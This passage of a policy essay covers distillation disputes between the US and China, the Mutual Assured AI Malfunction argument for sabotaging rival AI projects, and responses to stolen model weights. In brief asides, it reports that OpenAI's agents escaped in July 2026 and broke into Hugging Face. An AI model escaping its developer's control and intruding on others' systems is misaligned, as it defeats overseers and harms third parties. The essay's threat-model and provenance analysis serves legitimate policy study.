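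Just Security defends some of this restraint, arguing that a president who can choose whether to impose sanctions can offer to withhold them if the copying stops, and that automatic sanctions would leave nothing to bargain with. This works only if Chinese companies believe the sanctions might come, and each threat that isn't carried out makes the next one less believable. In July, when the White House accused Moonshot of copying Claude Fable, American officials also spoke of investigations and sanctions. Four months later, they had announced no sanctions over distillation.

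Measures that make copying harder seem to have had more effect. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Zhipu missed its November date for GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters. A person familiar with the matter said this was partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation. The November rule on renting chips abroad could delay the model into 2027. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power.

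These accounts come from anonymous sources, and a company behind schedule may prefer to blame Washington. Zhipu also released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, on 23 November and says a new design lets it match models three or four times its size. Still, the delay is some of the better evidence that distillation matters to Zhipu, since blocking it would slow only a company that needed it.

### China's answer

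Beijing has rejected the accusations each time. In July the commerce ministry called them "AI hegemony" and pointed out that some Chinese models had come out at about the same time as the American ones they were accused of copying (Global Times' *China slams US’ planned probe, sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026)). The timing is a reasonable argument against copying between any one such pair of models, but it does not rule out copying from earlier ones.

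The clearest warning came on 9 September, the day after the American advisory. The ministry said China would take "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese AI companies. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) also reports more conciliatory remarks. The ministry noted that the two presidents had agreed to hold talks between their governments on AI, and said China was willing to discuss the matter professionally.

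China has not said what the countermeasures would be. When the State Department sanctioned the entities linked to Ding in October, the ministry promised "necessary measures", again without details, according to the Associated Press's *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms* (2026). This vagueness helps Beijing, because American officials have to consider everything China might do, including another cut in rare-earth exports.

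China also tries to keep its own AI technology and experts from leaving. In 2020 it began requiring licences to export recommendation algorithms, which gave it a say in any sale of TikTok. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. In January 2026 the commerce ministry said it would examine whether Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company with Chinese founders, complied with export rules. The House committees say Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

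That last step would be a big change, since Chinese companies publish most of the best open-weight models. It would also undercut the ministry's argument that China shares its models with the world while the United States hoards them.

### Who may use the most restricted models

AI companies, rather than governments, have mostly decided which countries and customers to serve. Anthropic, for example, gave Claude Mythos Preview to a few dozen companies and to Britain's AI Security Institute. PBS reported in April that the president's chief of staff was due to meet Anthropic's chief executive about Mythos, but that is not evidence that officials chose the customers.

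The most direct attempt to control access came in January 2025, when the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule requiring a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, with easier terms for companies from 18 allies and partners. Foreign customers would not have needed a licence to send questions to a model through an API. In May 2025, just before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule.

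Since then Washington has put more effort into securing its own access. *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), the White House's summary of NSPM-11, says the memorandum directs agencies to get the most advanced models from several companies and aims to stop any supplier from cutting the government off. Part of the memorandum is classified and may say more about who else should have access.

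An American ally such as France or Japan can buy ordinary models freely, but its access to a restricted one depends on a private American company that has strong reasons not to upset Washington. Neither the company nor the American government has published rules on what access allies can count on.

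## Would states sabotage a rival's AI project?

Sanctions and security measures deal with people who take a model from its developer. Governments may also fear a model that a rival builds itself, because the rival could use it to dominate them or could lose control of it. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is the claim that states would sabotage such a project before the rival could finish it, and that expecting sabotage restrains them all. No state is publicly known to have sabotaged a rival's frontier AI project, so the claim rests on its logic and on the results of states' attacks on other targets, such as nuclear sites.

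### The argument and its escalation ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues set out MAIM in March 2025, as part of a strategy that also includes limits on the spread of chips and weights. The argument has four premises:

1. A rival with vastly better AI than anyone else's, or one that lost control of such an AI, would threaten other states' survival.
2. Those states could see the project coming in time to act.
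3. They could disable it at a cost they could bear.
4. Every state knows this, so each holds back.

The project that would worry rival states most is an "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AIs does AI research without human help and each generation designs the next. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on the possibility of doing a decade's research in a year. At that pace, a six-month lead would be worth five years of ordinary progress, so even a country only months behind might panic.

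The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War balance in which neither superpower dared to launch its nuclear weapons because the other could still destroy it in return. But nuclear retaliation comes after an attack, whereas a state would sabotage an AI project before the project did any harm. Hendrycks and Khoja compare such sabotage to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

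A state could choose from a ladder of measures and climb it only as far as it needed to.

| Rung | What a state might do | Main risk to that state |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Find out what the rival is building, where, and how far it has got | Small; states already spy on each other |
| Covert sabotage | Steal the weights, or have hackers and insiders quietly spoil the training | Exposure |
| Overt cyberattack | Openly disrupt the project's computers or their power and cooling | Retaliation in kind |
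| Physical attack | Destroy data centres | War |
| Wider hostilities | Threaten or attack things that have nothing to do with AI | A general war, perhaps a nuclear one |

In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, a defender of MAIM explains why theft can count as sabotage even though the victim keeps its model. The danger to a state comes from the gap between its rival's AI and its own, and a stolen copy narrows that gap, at least for a thief with enough chips to use it.

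MAIM is partly a forecast and partly advice. Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to discuss which projects would provoke sabotage and to let inspectors check data centres. They also want governments to avoid protecting their AI projects so heavily that rivals see it as a drastic escalation. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* presents a more aggressive version for a general audience, in which the United States should expand its cyberattack capabilities and warn rivals that any bid for superintelligence will provoke retaliation.

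### When would the threat deter?

Suppose a government values a successful bid for dominance at 100. If rivals disable the project, the government loses 40, and if it never makes the bid, it keeps a position worth 20. The numbers are invented, but they show what the argument depends on. If p is the chance that rivals disable the project, the bid is worth on average:

100 × (1 − p) − 40 × p = 100 − 140p

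The probability that rivals stop the project, p, is the chance that they find it in time multiplied by the chance that they then succeed in stopping it. Holding back is better when 100 − 140p is less than 20, so p must be greater than 80 ÷ 140, or about 0.57.

| Project | Chance that rivals find it in time | Chance that they stop it once found | Chance of being disabled (p) | Average value of the bid | Does the threat deter? |
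|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One large, visible site | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 | −0.8 | Yes |
| Hidden | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 | 32.8 | No |
| Spread over many sites | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.54 | 24.4 | No |
| Hidden and spread out | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 49.6 | No |

So a fairly modest improvement in hiding or dispersing the computers is enough to break deterrence in this example.

The value of holding back matters just as much. Iskander Rehman and two colleagues at RAND objected that a state loses about as much by halting its AI programme as by having rivals destroy it. If holding back is also worth minus 40, the threshold rises to 1, and the government would be no worse off for trying even if sabotage were certain. For the threat of sabotage to deter, holding back must be worth more than being sabotaged, which probably means that the rival must hold back too and be able to prove it.

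Sabotage may also only delay a project. If a damaged project still had an even chance of recovering and winning, a sabotaged bid would still be worth 30 on average, more than the 20 for restraint, so even certain sabotage would not deter it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, makes a similar argument in *Refining MAIM* (2025). It argues that sabotage would only slow a project down, so rivals would have to threaten things beyond the project to deter a determined state. In the example, raising the loss from 40 to 200 lowers the threshold to about 0.27. But MIRI considers this kind of deterrence, by punishment, much more likely to get out of control.

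Hendrycks and Khoja think the threat would be useful even against a state that ignored it. The state would have to spend money and effort protecting its project, which would slow its research. Its refusal to let anyone inspect the project would also reveal its intentions.

Nobody will believe the rival's threat to attack unless it would prefer attacking to waiting. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 30% chance that the project will end in its own subjugation, which it counts as a loss of 100. Its expected loss from waiting is 30. An attack with a 70% chance of success would cut that to 9, a gain of 21, but might start a war. If the rival counts a war as a loss of 200, attacking makes sense only if the chance of war is below about one in ten. If the war would be nuclear and count as a loss of 1,000, the chance must be below about one in fifty. A quiet cyberattack might meet that condition,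 but a missile strike on a data centre in Virginia or Inner Mongolia almost certainly would not.

*The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong* objects that MAIM does not settle into a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which neither side can do better by changing its own behaviour alone. This objection goes too far, because restraint is the better choice with the numbers for the large, visible site and a rival willing to attack, though not with the numbers for the hidden site.

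### How dangerous would a rival's AI be?

Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, doubts that one country will ever be able to impose its will on the rest. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he expects superintelligence to come in many small steps, and sooner in some fields than in others. Biology, for instance, is too complex for intelligence alone to bring quick results, and people would still have to test a discovery or manufacture a product before anyone gained much from it. Delaney adds in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* that even a very capable AI would struggle to neutralise a rival's nuclear forces. The rival can keep its nuclear command systems off outside networks, and an attack that missed a few dozen warheads would leave the attacker open to retaliation.

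Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one before anyone caught up. Most of the leading AI companies are planning for one, and a government can hardly base its security on the hope that they are all wrong. The record so far fits Mazarr's view better, since Chinese developers have stayed within months of the American leaders. But people were still directing the research during that time, so the record is weak evidence of what would happen if AI directed it.

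An AI that escaped its developer's control could harm every country, including the developer's allies, whether or not the developer had a lead over its rivals. Hendrycks and Khoja think even allies would be gravely concerned about a recursion.

Leaders will act on what they believe about AI, even if they are wrong. Mazarr says most reports suggest that Chinese experts see AI as a gradual competition in which using the technology matters as much as having the best model. Delaney notes that influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that today's kind of language model will lead to superintelligence. He still estimates a chance of about 70% that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence.

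### Red lines and visibility

A threat works best when the other side knows what would trigger it. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest fully automated AI research as a red line. MIRI thinks this is about as late as a rival could act, since the dangerous capability would already exist. A company might also approach the line gradually, automating half of its research, then three-quarters, then nearly all of it, and no single step would seem worth a war. This is already a practical problem, because AI has begun to speed up AI research.

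Drawing the line any earlier is hard because abilities tend to improve together. A model trained to write better software will probably also be better at AI research. Developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and they often find ways to make a model more capable after training it. A foreign government would have to judge all this from a distance.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague threats can deter. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said exactly how destructive, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid. Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO territory, where it is unclear at what point NATO would shoot one down, but the risk probably makes Russia more careful. These are good examples, but a blackout or an aircraft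 over Estonia is easy to notice, whereas a laboratory that goes from 80% to 95% automated research might look much the same from outside.

A rival can photograph a large data centre by satellite, and the centre's heat and power use are hard to disguise, but a better algorithm leaves no such traces. If researchers found a way to train the same model with a tenth of the computation, a project that needed 100 megawatts could fit into a 10-megawatt building that nobody was watching. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than MAIM's proponents admit.

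Spies inside a company could learn about its algorithms, and Hendrycks and Khoja consider security at most laboratories remarkably lax. OpenAI's slow response to its agents' escape in July 2026 is some evidence for this. Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to begin with ordinary espionage and later agree to inspections.

MIRI considers mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) circular, because a state is supposed to use the threat of sabotage to get inspections but needs the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Espionage gives the state some information without inspections, though the information is poor. But security measures against theft also keep out spies. Delaney lists not pursuing SL5, RAND's highest security level, among the policies that someone who favours MAIM over an American race for superintelligence might support. A government that wanted to prevent theft would advise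 its AI companies to pursue SL5.

### Could sabotage stop a project?

Frontier AI is an easy target in some respects. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that it depends on billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. The supply of the best chips is also fragile, and they think a powerful state could block it for months or years. But this would not affect the chips a rival already had, and if China did it, it would also cut off many of the chips its own companies use.

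Mazarr and his RAND colleagues consider the most extreme threat, a military attack on a rival's AI facilities, empty because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Hackers would have trouble too. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference, and they could go back to a copy saved before it began. Malware that damages chips would have to work on different machines run by different organisations, and operators could switch off the power before it spread to all of them.

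MIRI also draws on strategy games in which people play the American and Chinese governments. The players commonly sabotage each other's AI projects in secret, and both projects continue more slowly. MIRI's reviewer had not seen a game in which sabotage halted AI development, but acknowledged that the sample was small.

However, a delay may be enough for a rival that is close behind. If China were four months behind an American project, an attack that delayed the project by six months would put China in front. MIRI seems to underrate this. For a country as far behind as Russia, six months would change very little unless someone kept repeating the attacks.

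A developer that spreads a project across several sites to protect it from missiles may have to leave it more exposed to hackers, because the draft SL5 standard's limits on moving data between sites might make it infeasible to train one model across them. *Against racing to AGI (2025)*, which prefers deterrence to racing, warns that solving this problem could be dangerously destabilizing. If frontier projects could withstand hackers and saboteurs, rivals could threaten them only with missiles.

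### Attacking a nuclear power

Any attack on a Chinese or American project would be an attack on a country with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney point to the first Trump administration's 2018 nuclear policy, which allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might decide they would rather risk American dominance than nuclear war.

Hendrycks and Khoja use this kind of threat to show that vague red lines can work. If they are right about its effect, the threat also deters the large cyberattacks that MAIM might require.

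Hendrycks and Khoja think attitudes will change. They note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They argue that pursuing total dominance through superintelligence could count as an act of war, so sabotaging the attempt would be self-defence. But the victim would have to accept this too. An American president would be under great pressure to treat sabotage of US data centres as an attack on the country, whatever the attacker said about the balance of power.

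Wildeford and Delaney also object that sabotage is hard to attribute, whereas a country under nuclear attack would know who was responsible. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does not need attribution, because an expensive project that keeps failing discourages its owner whoever is to blame. That reply works if the only aim is to hold back the project. But they also want the lower rungs of the ladder to warn a rival that it has gone too far, and sabotage that looks like an ordinary software fault can't do that. Sabotage noticeable enough to serve as a warning may lead the victim to retaliate.

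### The temptation to strike early

Suppose a state has a 70% chance of stopping a project today, but only a 30% chance next year, when the rival will have moved it somewhere safer. The state would know much more next year about whether the project was dangerous, but it would still be tempted to attack now, on worse evidence, and might hit a project that would never have led to superintelligence. Mazarr adds that whichever side finished first could prevent the other from attacking at all, which is another reason not to wait. He and his colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

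Hendrycks and Khoja think these dangers come from the race for superintelligence and would exist even if nobody had thought of MAIM. They think a country such as Russia might even prefer outright war if it lost hope of sabotaging or stealing the leading models. In their view, clear warnings and inspections would make a bad situation safer.

They are probably right that the fear would exist anyway, but adopting MAIM as policy could make it worse, because armed forces would prepare for such attacks and expect them from others. Accidents would also be harder to interpret. Hugging Face did not know at first that OpenAI's agents were behind the July break-in. If two governments had been expecting sabotage from each other, one might have wrongly blamed the other.

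### What earlier preventive attacks achieved

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says a regime based on threats of sabotage may be the default, and mentions several attempts to sabotage nuclear programmes. Such attempts date back to the Second World War, when the Allies sabotaged Germany's programme.

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor that France had supplied to Iraq, shortly before it was due to start operating. Iraq never got the reactor working, but the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded from Iraqi sources that the raid also led Saddam Hussein to start a secret nuclear weapons programme. The programme took a slower technical route and was badly run, yet a decade later Iraq was close to being able to make a bomb. The programme ended only with the 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed.

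Stuxnet, a computer worm that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, made centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant spin at destructive speeds while their controls showed nothing wrong. It is the obvious model for covertly sabotaging an AI project. MIRI estimates that it affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have, which fits the usual figure of about 1,000 out of 9,000. Iran replaced them and had about 19,000 centrifuges installed by 2013. Stuxnet probably delayed Iran's nuclear program somewhat, and it did not start a war.

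In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. American bombers dropped 14 of the heaviest bunker-busting bombs in the world, most of them on Fordow, an enrichment plant inside a mountain. The Pentagon estimated that the attacks had set the programme back by up to two years, though an early intelligence assessment had suggested only months. Iran stopped cooperating with international inspectors, who could no longer account for about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, so the attackers knew less than before about what was left. In February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again.

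All three attacks slowed a programme without ending it. Iraq worked in secret after the attack on Osirak, and Iran shut out the inspectors after the 2025 strikes. In the numerical example, both responses would lower the chance that the next attack succeeds.

A bombed AI project might in some ways recover faster than Iraq's nuclear programme did after its reactor was bombed, because a developer can keep copies of its weights and training code in several places. The chips are harder to replace, particularly for a country that cannot legally buy them. AI also moves so fast that a six-month delay might matter more than a two-year delay to a nuclear programme.

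Iraq and Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The closest precedent for a nuclear-armed target is North Korea, which tested its first bomb in 2006. Reuters reported in 2015 that the United States had tried to use a version of Stuxnet against North Korea's weapons programme about five years earlier, but could not reach the computers that ran the programme because the country's networks were so isolated. The attempt shows that a state may try covert sabotage against a nuclear power, and that isolation can defeat it. SL5 would isolate a developer's weights in much the same way.

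Ukraine's drone attack on Russia's nuclear-capable bombers in June 2025 is one recent example of a physical attack on a nuclear power's most valuable forces. Ukraine smuggled the drones into Russia on lorries and destroyed some of the bombers. Russia did not respond with a nuclear strike. But the two countries had been at war for more than three years, and Ukraine had much less to lose from escalation than China or the United States would have.

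### Iran's attacks on data centres in 2026

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Another landed near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it. The Uptime Institute, a data-centre advisory body, called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on one of the largest cloud providers (Tom's Hardware, *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*). According to Fortune (2026), the strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and the water used to fight the fires caused further damage.

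*AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (Goldman, 2026) reports that by August Iran and the United States had attacked at least five data centres in the region. One was in Iran, and the United States struck it in response. Iran had also published a list of 29 technology sites it planned to hit, including some belonging to Google, Microsoft and Nvidia.

AWS divides each region into zones so that if one fails, the others can take over. The damage in Bahrain exceeded what this design could withstand, and the whole region went offline when a second zone failed in April. Markovic (2026) reports in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* that in September AWS acknowledged it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or in one of its three Emirati zones. Most customers had already moved elsewhere, many of them using backups.

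The attacks confirm that data centres are vulnerable. A few cheap drones put some of the world's best-funded computing facilities out of action for more than six months. An insurance executive told Goldman that data centres are essentially giant warehouses full of expensive equipment, and that little can be done to protect them from bombs and drones.

Iran's attacks on Amazon are weaker evidence about whether states would sabotage a rival's AI project. Iran said it had hit Amazon because the company supports American military intelligence, and it wanted to cause economic pain. There is no report that the attacks delayed a frontier model. Iran was also already at war with the United States, and the buildings were in small countries without nuclear weapons. China would take a much greater risk by attacking a data centre in Texas in peacetime.

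Iran has since tried to use this vulnerability as a deterrent. *Iran threatens US-owned data centers* (Cook, 2026) reports that on 30 November Mohsen Rezaei, the head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, threatened to attack American-linked data centres in the Middle East if the United States resumed its strikes. He said this would cause the century's greatest economic crisis. The threat is deterrence by punishment, meant to prevent air strikes on Iran rather than to stop anyone from building an AI.

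It is too early to say whether the threat has worked. President Trump had said on 29 November that there should be no new attack on Iran until Israel had a stable government, but he gave no sign that data centres were the reason. Andreas Krieg, a security scholar at King's College London, thinks the threat is also meant to get Gulf governments to urge Washington not to attack (Wen, 2026, *伊朗警告：再开战将重击美国经济命脉*, Global Times).

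Wen also cites a Reuters report that the Emirates are reconsidering their plans for a huge AI campus with American companies. They may spread it over several smaller sites, with air defences and underground protection. A government that has been bombed has more reason to pay for burying its data centres, though Hendrycks and Khoja may well be right that this is hard to do.

### Staying vulnerable or building defences

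MAIM's supporters want rivals' AI projects to remain visible and vulnerable, so that nobody can safely bid for dominance. Several RAND researchers recommend nearly the opposite. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. Each would also keep up in AI, watch the other closely, and hide, disperse and harden its own systems so that they are hard to destroy. He argues that MAIM gets the lesson of the Cold War backwards, because peace then depended on neither side being able to disarm the other with a first strike.

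Frelinger and Mueller also draw on the Cold War in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026). They want the American AI industry to be resilient enough to survive an attack and keep working, so that an enemy would have less to gain from attacking it. This is deterrence by denial, aimed at saboteurs.

The weakness of this approach is that a rival cannot easily tell whether a country is protecting its AI project against attack or preparing to dominate everyone else. Mazarr relies on promises and reassurance to address this, but concedes that the two countries trust each other too little for promises to be enough. His approach makes more sense if AI progress stays gradual, because if a sudden leap is possible, a rival should fear a well-protected project.

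Delaney has tried to estimate the odds of the whole argument. Besides his 70% for China's fears, he gives a 60% chance that China would respond with attacks that delayed American AI by at least six months. If it did, he gives a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplied together, these come to about 25%. Raising each figure by just ten points gives 39%, and lowering each by ten gives 15%. But even 15% is high for a series of events that includes large-scale Chinese sabotage of American industry, especially from someone who had earlier co-written one of the main critiques of MAIM.

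American policy currently leans towards protection, as the national security memorandum of June 2026 shows. But protections take years to build, and the largest AI data centres are still easy to find in satellite photographs.

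## What could a powerful state do after a theft had succeeded?

States that threaten sabotage hope to stop a rival before it has a dangerous AI. After a successful theft, the rival already has one, and the victim cannot take it back. Even if the thief handed over a disk containing the AI, no inspector could confirm that no other copies remained.

The victim can still try to make the copy less useful, keep it from spreading further, or punish the thief. Its priorities should depend on what the thief wants. Lohn (2026) told a US congressional commission in *Andrew Lohn Testimony* that China might steal AI technology both to help its own industry and to undermine American markets and influence. If a company sold a stolen model cheaply around the world, American developers would be hurt but would see it happening, whereas they might never find out if a spy agency used the model in private.

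### Noticing the theft and naming the thief

A victim might learn of a theft from unusual traffic leaving its network, from its own spies in the thief's country, or from a model elsewhere that looks suspiciously like its own. None of these is reliable. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, polled ten people at an AI security workshop, who on average gave a 46.9% chance that the US government would discover a state's theft of model weights within a month. The poll is tiny, but OpenAI's slow reaction to its escaped agents in July 2026 suggests that the participants were not too pessimistic. A month is long enough for a thief to copy the weights, move them to isolated machines and get the model running.

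The victim then has to work out who did it. Investigators compare the intruders' tools, servers and habits with those from earlier break-ins, but a careful thief can fake all of these. An intelligence agency may have better evidence, such as an intercepted message, but publishing it would show the thief how the agency got it. A government could therefore be sure who the thief was and still fail to convince the allies whose help it needs.

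The Republic of Agora (2025) carries a report on cyber war games in which uncertainty about who had attacked made players respond more slowly and tentatively. In a game about Russia, one security company was highly confident that the Russian government was responsible, another blamed activists, and the NSA was undecided. Some players still wanted to accuse Russia and start retaliating because the attack was so severe. A model theft causes no immediate damage or injuries, so leaders would feel less pressure to act before they were certain.

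### Can a test show that a model is a stolen copy?

If the suspect model is on sale, its alleged owner can test it by sending it questions. According to *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, a 2025 paper on such tests, the owner can usually examine every part of its own model but may only be able to query the suspect through an API. The owner has to decide whether someone made the suspect from the original, by training it further or storing its weights less precisely, or trained it independently.

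*TokenPrint* (2026) puts 250 factual questions to each model and compares the tokens that the models rank highest. The score for each question is the number of tokens that appear on both models' lists divided by the number that appear on either. If one model's top four are Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne and Perth, and the other's are Canberra, Sydney, Perth and Hobart, they share three of five different tokens, so the score is 0.6. Across 32 models with documented family histories, more closely related models tended to have higher scores. But according to the paper, a model's outputs cannot reliably establish exactly where it came from.

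Two models can resemble each other even if no weights were stolen, because they were trained on the same data or because one was distilled from the other. A company caught with stolen weights would probably claim that it had only distilled the model, which would be believable because so many companies have been accused of distillation.

A thief can also alter the copy. *Stemma* (2026) explains that many earlier tests for copied models depend on the particular wording of a model's responses, which can change when someone trains the model further or deploys it with different instructions. Its method ignores the wording and sorts responses into a limited set of decisions, then checks whether the suspect model has inherited the original's pattern of decisions. This method separated related from unrelated models more consistently than the earlier tests.

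Another approach relies on the order in which the model saw its training data, which only the developer should know. A model remembers recent training examples better than early ones. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, published in 2025, uses this to check whether a suspect model's behaviour correlates with the order of the original's training data. If the developer shuffled the data randomly, an unrelated model should show no such correlation except by chance. A correlation would therefore be better evidence than a general resemblance, although a new model might also show one if a rival had stolen the data and its order and trained the model on them.

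A developer could prepare for theft by making the model memorise a random string, which could later help identify a stolen copy. If each stored copy had a different string, the developer might also learn which one the thief took. But the developer would have to modify the model before the theft, and a thief who suspected this might train the string out.

All these tests need answers or text from the suspect model, and an army that runs a stolen model on a closed network provides neither. A match also would not identify the thief, since the company selling the copy might have got it from someone else. The tests are therefore much better suited to a lawsuit or a sanctions case than to a decision about military force.

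### The options, from patching to air strikes

**Patching and hardening** don't require knowing who stole the model, so a government can start as soon as it suspects a theft. The model's owner can also run it to look for the weaknesses that the thief's copy would find. If each running copy found one serious software flaw a week, a gang with one copy would find four in a month. An owner with 1,000 copies could find thousands, perhaps including the gang's four. But a fix doesn't protect a hospital until the hospital installs it, and the gang needs only one unpatched flaw.

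In *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024) likewise expect countermeasures to require advanced AI, just as vaccine research requires scientists to handle dangerous pathogens. Nobody can protect people in advance against every virus that a model might help design, so defending against biological weapons mostly means detecting outbreaks early and having treatments ready.

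**Racing ahead** would let the stolen copy go out of date. If a thief who had been six months behind caught up through the theft, then progressed at half the owner's speed, the gap would grow by half a month every month, and the owner would need a year to regain its old lead. This helps only if the danger depends on the gap between the two sides. The owner would also be hurrying to build a more powerful model, which the same thief could steal unless the owner improved its security first.

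**Cutting off chips and cloud services** limits how much the holder can do with the model. It can stop a small country from running tens of thousands of agents, but is unlikely to stop it from running a single copy. Rented chips are the easiest to cut off, since a cloud company can close an account in minutes. But the company has to know which account is running the stolen model, and ordinary customers would object if it searched the machines they rent.

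**Sanctions and expulsions** require attribution that other governments will accept, a thief with something to lose, and a demand that the thief can meet. Demanding that the thief not publish the model or pass it on is better than demanding its deletion, which nobody can check, because the owner could test any suspicious model that appeared elsewhere. The thief would also have its own reason to comply, since sharing the model would give away its advantage. A government might therefore do better to reserve its harshest sanctions for further spread than to impose them all for the theft itself.

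**Cyber operations** are most likely to succeed in the first hours after a theft, when the stolen model may still be on a server the thief rented as a temporary stop. Once the thief has made backups and moved the model to an isolated network, an attack can delay its use but can't erase the model. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, writes that publicly known cyber operations have largely fallen short of strategic expectations, though AI may change that.

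**Raids and strikes** destroy chips more reliably than files. If the holder keeps five copies and the attacker has an 80% chance of finding each one, the chance of finding all five is about 33%. With ten copies, it is 11%. Past attacks on nuclear sites slowed programmes without ending them, and those programmes depended on equipment that is much harder to move than a drive. A raid by soldiers can at least capture drives, as well as people who know where the other copies went.

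### Three different holders

The same measure can work well against one holder and hardly at all against another.

| Response | Nuclear-armed rival | Small state | Criminals or terrorists sheltered by a state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching and hardening | Useful, but the rival can also search for flaws on a large scale | Very useful | The best defence against hacking; weaker against biological weapons |
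| Racing ahead | Restores the lead, slowly if the rival has many chips | Works well, since the state cannot train a successor | No help against a single attack |
| Cutting off chips and cloud | Slows a rival with its own chips | Keeps use small | Can end rented use; a few smuggled servers are enough |
| Sanctions and expulsions | Costly for both sides | Strong if the state depends on foreign trade or protection | Must fall mainly on the host |
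| Cyber operations | Delay at best, with a risk of retaliation | A better chance of success | Useful if the machines are online |
| Raids or strikes | Risk of nuclear war | Possible, with no assurance of getting every copy | Possible, but may mean war with the host |

Because China has many chips and a hold over rare-earth metals, the United States would be limited mostly to improving security, speeding up research and tightening chip controls. A strike on North Korea would be almost as unattractive as one on China because North Korea has nuclear weapons, and more sanctions would add little because the country is already under so many.

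A small state without nuclear weapons is the most exposed to pressure. A Gulf government, for example, might promise to delete the stolen model to keep its supply of American chips, and Washington would have to decide whether a promise was enough.

If a group holding stolen AI is sheltered by another state, the victim first has to deal with that state. In January 2022 Russia arrested members of the ransomware gang REvil at Washington's request, but such cooperation largely stopped after Russia invaded Ukraine the next month. In 2001 the Taliban refused to hand over Osama bin Laden, and the United States invaded Afghanistan. The United States could not realistically have invaded Russia to catch a ransomware gang, so a group in a nuclear-armed country gets some of its host's protection. Such a group may also be the hardest holder of stolen AI to deter, if its members do not care what happens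 to the host.

### The A. Q. Khan network

The nearest historical case began in the Netherlands in the 1970s. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch engineering contractor. According to Nuclear Engineering International, he gained access there to technology developed for Urenco, a European consortium that enriches uranium in fast-spinning centrifuges. Enrichment concentrates the kind of uranium that can fuel a reactor or, at higher concentrations, a bomb. Khan took centrifuge designs home and used European suppliers to build the plant that enriched uranium for Pakistan's first bomb. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because prosecutors had not properly served the summons.

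Khan then became a seller. His network gave Iran centrifuge drawings and samples in the late 1980s and is believed to have sent North Korea about two dozen centrifuges around 2000, according to *AQ Khan Redux?*, a study by the British defence think tank RUSI. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Pakistan Network* reports that North Korea paid for blueprints with missile technology. Libya bought the most complete package. The Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network* puts Libya's purchases, which included warhead designs, at $100 million over ten years.

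In October 2003 American and allied officials stopped the *BBC China*, a German-owned ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. RUSI's *The nuclear black market* calls this the first major success of the Proliferation Security Initiative, an informal arrangement among states to intercept weapons shipments. Two months later Libya gave up its nuclear programme. The seizure helped, but Libya had been under sanctions for years and had begun secret talks with Britain and the United States in March. Its disclosures exposed the rest of the network that had supplied it. Dawn's *Khan network supplied N-parts made in Europe, Southeast Asia* describes roughly half a dozen key workshops that made or assembled components. The authorities shut down the best known, in Malaysia.

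Khan escaped serious punishment. He confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004, President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him the next day, and Pakistan never let American investigators question him. The United States needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan, and Pakistan had nuclear weapons.

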